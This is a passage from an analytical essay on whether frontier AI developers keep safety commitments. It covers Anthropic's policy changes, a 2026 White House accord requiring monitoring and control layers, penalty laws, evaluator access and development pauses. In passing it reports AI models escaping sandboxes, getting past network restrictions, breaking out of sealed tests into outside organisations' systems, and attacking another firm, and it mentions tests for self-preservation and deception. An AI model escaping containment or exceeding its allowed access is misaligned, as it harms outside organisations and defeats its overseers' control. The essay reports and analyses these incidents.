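An exit clause might instead work like the fine at the day-care centres, by showing the company what it would have to do to leave its commitment. The clauses require little more than explanations and lobbying, so leaving looks easy. But Anthropic didn't have to meet even those requirements, because it rewrote the policy instead of invoking the clause. Karnofsky argued that invoking it would have taught other developers that they could scrap commitments once these became inconvenient enough, and would probably have alarmed nobody.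 If a company can amend its policy whenever it likes, the difficulty of leaving depends on how people react to the amendment rather than on the exit clause.

Karnofsky's account supports part of the claim that written agreements make people calculate. Because one finding would have had severe consequences under the policy, people had a reason to avoid reaching it. A vaguer promise would have put less pressure on that judgement. He also warns that staff who find a requirement unreasonable may try to follow its wording but not its purpose.

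However, the same written policy had strengthened Anthropic's safeguards when the target was within reach. The simplest explanation is that the embarrassment of breaking a promise outweighed the gain from missing a moderately demanding standard, but not the gain from avoiding a pause of several years. If so, a company that had never written the promise down would have been no more willing to pause.

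Several kinds of evidence could help distinguish these explanations. If developers use exit clauses as reciprocity, they should relax particular safeguards soon after a rival does, by about as much, and restore them when the rival does. If the clauses only state how much burden developers will accept, developers should leave when their own burden grows, whatever the rival has done. Version 3.0 fits reciprocity poorly, because Anthropic's announcement cited general competition and technical obstacles but no particular breach by a rival. Internal records could also show whether staff began to discuss the burden of a safeguard only after someone had written a threshold or an exit clause.

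One company's decision can't show whether written commitments affect how careful developers are. Researchers would need to compare similar developers with and without written thresholds, and with and without exit clauses. But the leading developers adopted similar policies at about the same time and have faced the same market and politics since, while companies without such policies differ from them in size, country and distance from the frontier. Nobody can therefore say with confidence whether Anthropic would have been more or less careful without its policy.

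### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that others, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, attended without signing.

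The one-page accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". On the day of the signing, Gold and Talcott (2026) reported in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that the accord raised questions about enforcement. The text leaves open the possibility of turning its terms into law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The same article quotes the companies' statement that they will act whether or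 not anyone requires them to.

Each company's promises hold even if another company breaks its own. The accord makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. It sets no threshold at which a company must stop. This arrangement avoids the problems of exit clauses, but signatories can respond to a breach only by speaking out or leaving.

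The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. On 3 December, its members met the six companies and set dates for some of the terms, which CNA (2026), a Singaporean news organisation, reports from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
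| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still described the accord as nonbinding after the meeting. But the dates correct one weakness of the 2023 commitments, because outsiders can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. They will find it harder to learn what the auditor discovers, because its reports go to the board committee and the four layers don't require a company to publish them. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still ignore a serious warning without outsiders knowing.

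### Laws that penalise a breach

Several laws now attach penalties to promises of this kind. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a related measure, SB 315. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

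These amounts differ greatly in how much they could deter. Suppose that delaying a release for extra tests would cost a developer $100 million, and that regulators discover half of all breaches. The penalty must then exceed $200 million to make the delay worthwhile, far above the maximum for a single violation in New York or California. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of $40 billion is $1.2 billion, which would be enough even if regulators discovered only one breach in ten. But a maximum fine deters only if the company expects the regulator to impose it, and the Commission has had little time to show whether it will.

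The laws also let companies decide much of what they commit to. Karnofsky notes that lawmakers have come nowhere near requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain circumstances. California's law holds a developer to its own framework, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Fining a company for breaking its own rules encourages it to follow them, but also to write rules that are easy to follow. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy may carry no fine.

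## Cooperation among AI developers without a binding agreement

AI developers have sometimes helped a rival or held back their own work when no contract or law required it. If any company has a cooperative disposition, it should show in cases like these. But a company can also have selfish reasons for restraint, such as avoiding liability for an accident or improving its reputation before a share sale.

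### Testing a rival's models and sharing warnings

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe Anthropic's half, which looked for models that flattered users, helped them do harm or tried to preserve themselves. Both companies eased some of their safeguards for the tests, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

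Each company gave up staff time and let a competitor publish its models' faults. The risk was modest, because both published on the same day and OpenAI (2025) could point out in its report that it had since launched an improved model, GPT-5. In return, each got free testing and good publicity. Reciprocity is enough to explain the exchange. If a company kept testing a rival's models after the rival had stopped, that would be much better evidence of a disposition to cooperate.

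Developers also exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members probably give up little by sharing much of this. Someone who has found a way past one company's safeguards may well try it on another's, so every member gains if all of them share what they find. A member would give up more by telling rivals about a flaw that only its own model has. Outsiders can't see which kind of warning the members send, or whether some receive more than they share.

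### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI made a larger sacrifice in August 2026, when it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got past network restrictions. It also decided not to release GPT-6 Astra's successor, which had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

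A purely selfish company might have done the same. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another firm, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits and driven customers away. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the Federal Trade Commission had also opened an investigation of the whole industry by early October.

It is also unclear whether the two companies were responding to each other. Anthropic interrupted some of its riskier training that summer, but it had had accidents too, in which Claude models got out of sealed tests and into outside organisations' systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). This conditional offer left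 open who would go first.

### The promise to admit evaluators

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps towards slower progress. Developers would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", companies in democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of development, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

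The first step requires a company to give up secrecy and may embarrass it, but needn't slow its work much. This step could also make the second possible, because evaluators inside each company could tell whether that company was keeping to an agreed pace.

Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, though he added that research itself was unlikely to slow. Meta replied that an industry-wide slowdown was not needed. Another developer therefore committed at once to the less demanding part of the plan, but none did so for the more demanding part.

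In October, Anthropic gave staff of the evaluator METR access to its systems. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. The terms for two of these arrangements appear in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and in a commentary by Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

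| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, relevant training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Company's control over publication | Can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
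| Evaluator's remedy | Can publicly question a redaction | Can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of employee-like access. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

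Both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. The first one it named was Accenture, a consultancy that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and will be paid by Anthropic for the work. Other evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with significant business ties to a developer should do this job.

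The companies thus matched each other, but each delivered somewhat less than its chief executive had announced. One would expect this if the promise was easy to make and the difficulty came later, when lawyers had to decide which documents outsiders could read. Even so, by November both companies had let outsiders see more than any law required.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced steps that slowed Anthropic's development. Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, that more than a hundred other staff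 would follow, and that Amodei denied any incident had caused the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival was three months, a six-week delay could erase almost half of it, though continued smaller-scale research would reduce the loss. The delay also came during a period of very fast progress. In early November, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is rough, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. At double speed, a company could stop completely for six weeks in a year and still make almost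 1.8 times as much progress as it used to.

The sharpest criticism of the delay comes from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check it. Only Anthropic knew the original date and will decide when its safeguards are good enough to begin. It kept releasing products in the meantime, including two new models on 9 November. But its share-sale prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed.

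The share sale, which raised $81.3 billion for Anthropic on 19 November, is an obvious alternative motive, though it is hard to say whether it gave the company more or less reason to delay. A reputation for caution might attract investors and regulators, but the prospectus listed the delay as a business risk, which could only put buyers off. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

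Amodei also asked Congress to make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. This could be an offer to accept a heavier burden if every developer shares it, or an attempt by a leading company to slow the companies behind it. In September, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was calling for slower progress while it was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares.

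No rival had publicly matched the delay by early December. A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that developers agree not to pass a common level of capability until they could monitor their models better. Both proposals were meant for the industry to adopt together. Google seems to have continued as before. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article openly hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. However, Google would have trained these models earlier, so their release is weak evidence of how it responded.

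Pachocki's proposal at least addresses detection. One of his measures is perplexity, or how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its own models on a sample of its internal code. But each developer uses different data, and Exame notes that later training can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit on this measure and still build more capable models than its competitors.

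### What a disposition is in an organisation

A person can keep a promise out of habit, but a company's decision to delay a model passes through researchers, managers, directors and lawyers, any of whom may ask what the company would lose. A company has a cooperative disposition to the extent that its people exercise restraint without first having to show that it benefits the company. For instance, a rule might let any engineer stop a training run after an alarm, and require whoever wants to restart it to justify doing so.

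Amodei presented Anthropic's November measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company's leaders will review the situation in January and decide again. They may do so out of real concern for the public, but acting on such concern case by case is closer to altruism than to a disposition.

The founders are the most visible place to look for something more durable. saanyaojha, in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, observes that Amodei argued for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead, while Anthropic was catching up, and after it had taken the lead. This is evidence of a stable conviction and against the idea that he discovered the danger once he had a lead to protect. But arguing for regulation is much easier than slowing down. In February 2026, under the same founders, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause,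 and Williams and Freund report that its main justification was a collective action problem. A constrained maximiser that expected its rivals to race would also have dropped the promise.

Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, longer than the delay it announced in November. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, as Tech Trenches quotes him. Anthropic began holding the model back in the same month that it withdrew a general promise of restraint. The founders' beliefs can't have changed much between the two decisions. The difference may be that holding back Mythos had a foreseeable end, while keeping the promise might have set the company back for years.

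### Staff who sign, resign or stay

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for the means to control the pace of AI development, but the letter didn't commit any employer to slowing down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz lists OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, among the signatories, along with Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders. Anthropic also endorsed the letter as a company. Its employees therefore took little risk by signing, and the number of signatures is weak evidence of how much staff would give up for the letter's aims.

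Recruits can still give AI companies a reason to act with restraint. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is part of what he calls a "Race to the Top", and it doesn't require any company to be disposed to cooperate. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic. If so, rivals may overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits, and the incentive could fade once those rivals learn this.

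Resignations show conviction more clearly, because the person gives something up, but they also end that person's influence within the company. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, left and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but dissolved the team around the time he left. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. If the most worried people keep leaving, a company can become less cautious without anyone deciding that it should.

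Dismissals could have the same effect. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, the firings could hinder evaluators, who depend on people willing to talk to them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

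### Ownership structures meant to protect a mission

Founders and staff can leave, so both companies also tried to build their purpose into their governance. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company to raise money, capped investors' returns, and left the nonprofit's board in charge.

The board used its power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back, and he returned within five days. Many of them would soon be able to sell their shares, so they had a financial reason as well as loyalty to want him back. The board had the legal right to remove him but couldn't make the staff stay. In October 2025, to compete for capital, OpenAI removed the caps on returns and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit.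 The attorneys general of California and Delaware scrutinised the plan and helped to preserve part of the old structure. The nonprofit kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the power to appoint the board.

Anthropic's version is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them have left. The Trust therefore adds little protection for now if founders and staff agree to race. It might matter more once the people whose convictions it was meant to outlast have left. Mowshowitz doubts that it would do much for safety even then, because it looks to him like a body for ordinary good governance.

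In the same prospectus, Anthropic told investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Shareholders who bought after reading this will find it harder to object to either outcome. Mowshowitz also interpreted the filing to mean that, beyond admitting evaluators, Anthropic would pace its development only if the whole industry did. The delay Anthropic announced a month later went slightly further than he had expected from the filing.

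### Telling a disposition from a calculation

A single costly act can't show whether a company is disposed to cooperate or has calculated that cooperating is in its interest. Suppose an observer thinks the two are equally likely. Suppose also that a company with the disposition would delay a model 90 per cent of the time when its safeguards weren't ready, and that a calculating company would do so 60 per cent of the time while regulators and journalists were watching closely. A delay should raise the observer's confidence that the company has the disposition from 50 to only 60 per cent.

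Suppose the attention then fades and a rival takes the lead, so that a calculating company would delay only 10 per cent of the time. If the company delays again, the observer's confidence should rise to about 93 per cent. The second delay is much stronger evidence than the first, even if both last equally long and cost the same, because a calculating company would have been less likely to choose it.

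Most of the acts described here took place under the first kind of condition. OpenAI's pauses followed accidents, and both companies made their evaluator pledges while under intense scrutiny. Even the proposals for voluntary pausing assume outside pressure. The purely voluntary version in *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) relies on public pressure to make developers stop. Anthropic began holding back Mythos before the summer's accidents, which makes that case more informative, but releasing a model that is good at breaking into computers could also have exposed the company to liability.

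A company that won't slow down alone may still be willing to join others in slowing down. To find out, somebody would have to offer it a joint slowdown with reliable checks.

Anthropic's commitment will face a small test in January 2027, because the company has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards by then. The share sale will be over, and Google or OpenAI may have moved ahead. If Anthropic begins on time, outsiders won't know whether the safeguards were ready or the company was no longer willing to wait. METR's staff might be able to tell them, if they can see the internal discussion and publish what they find.
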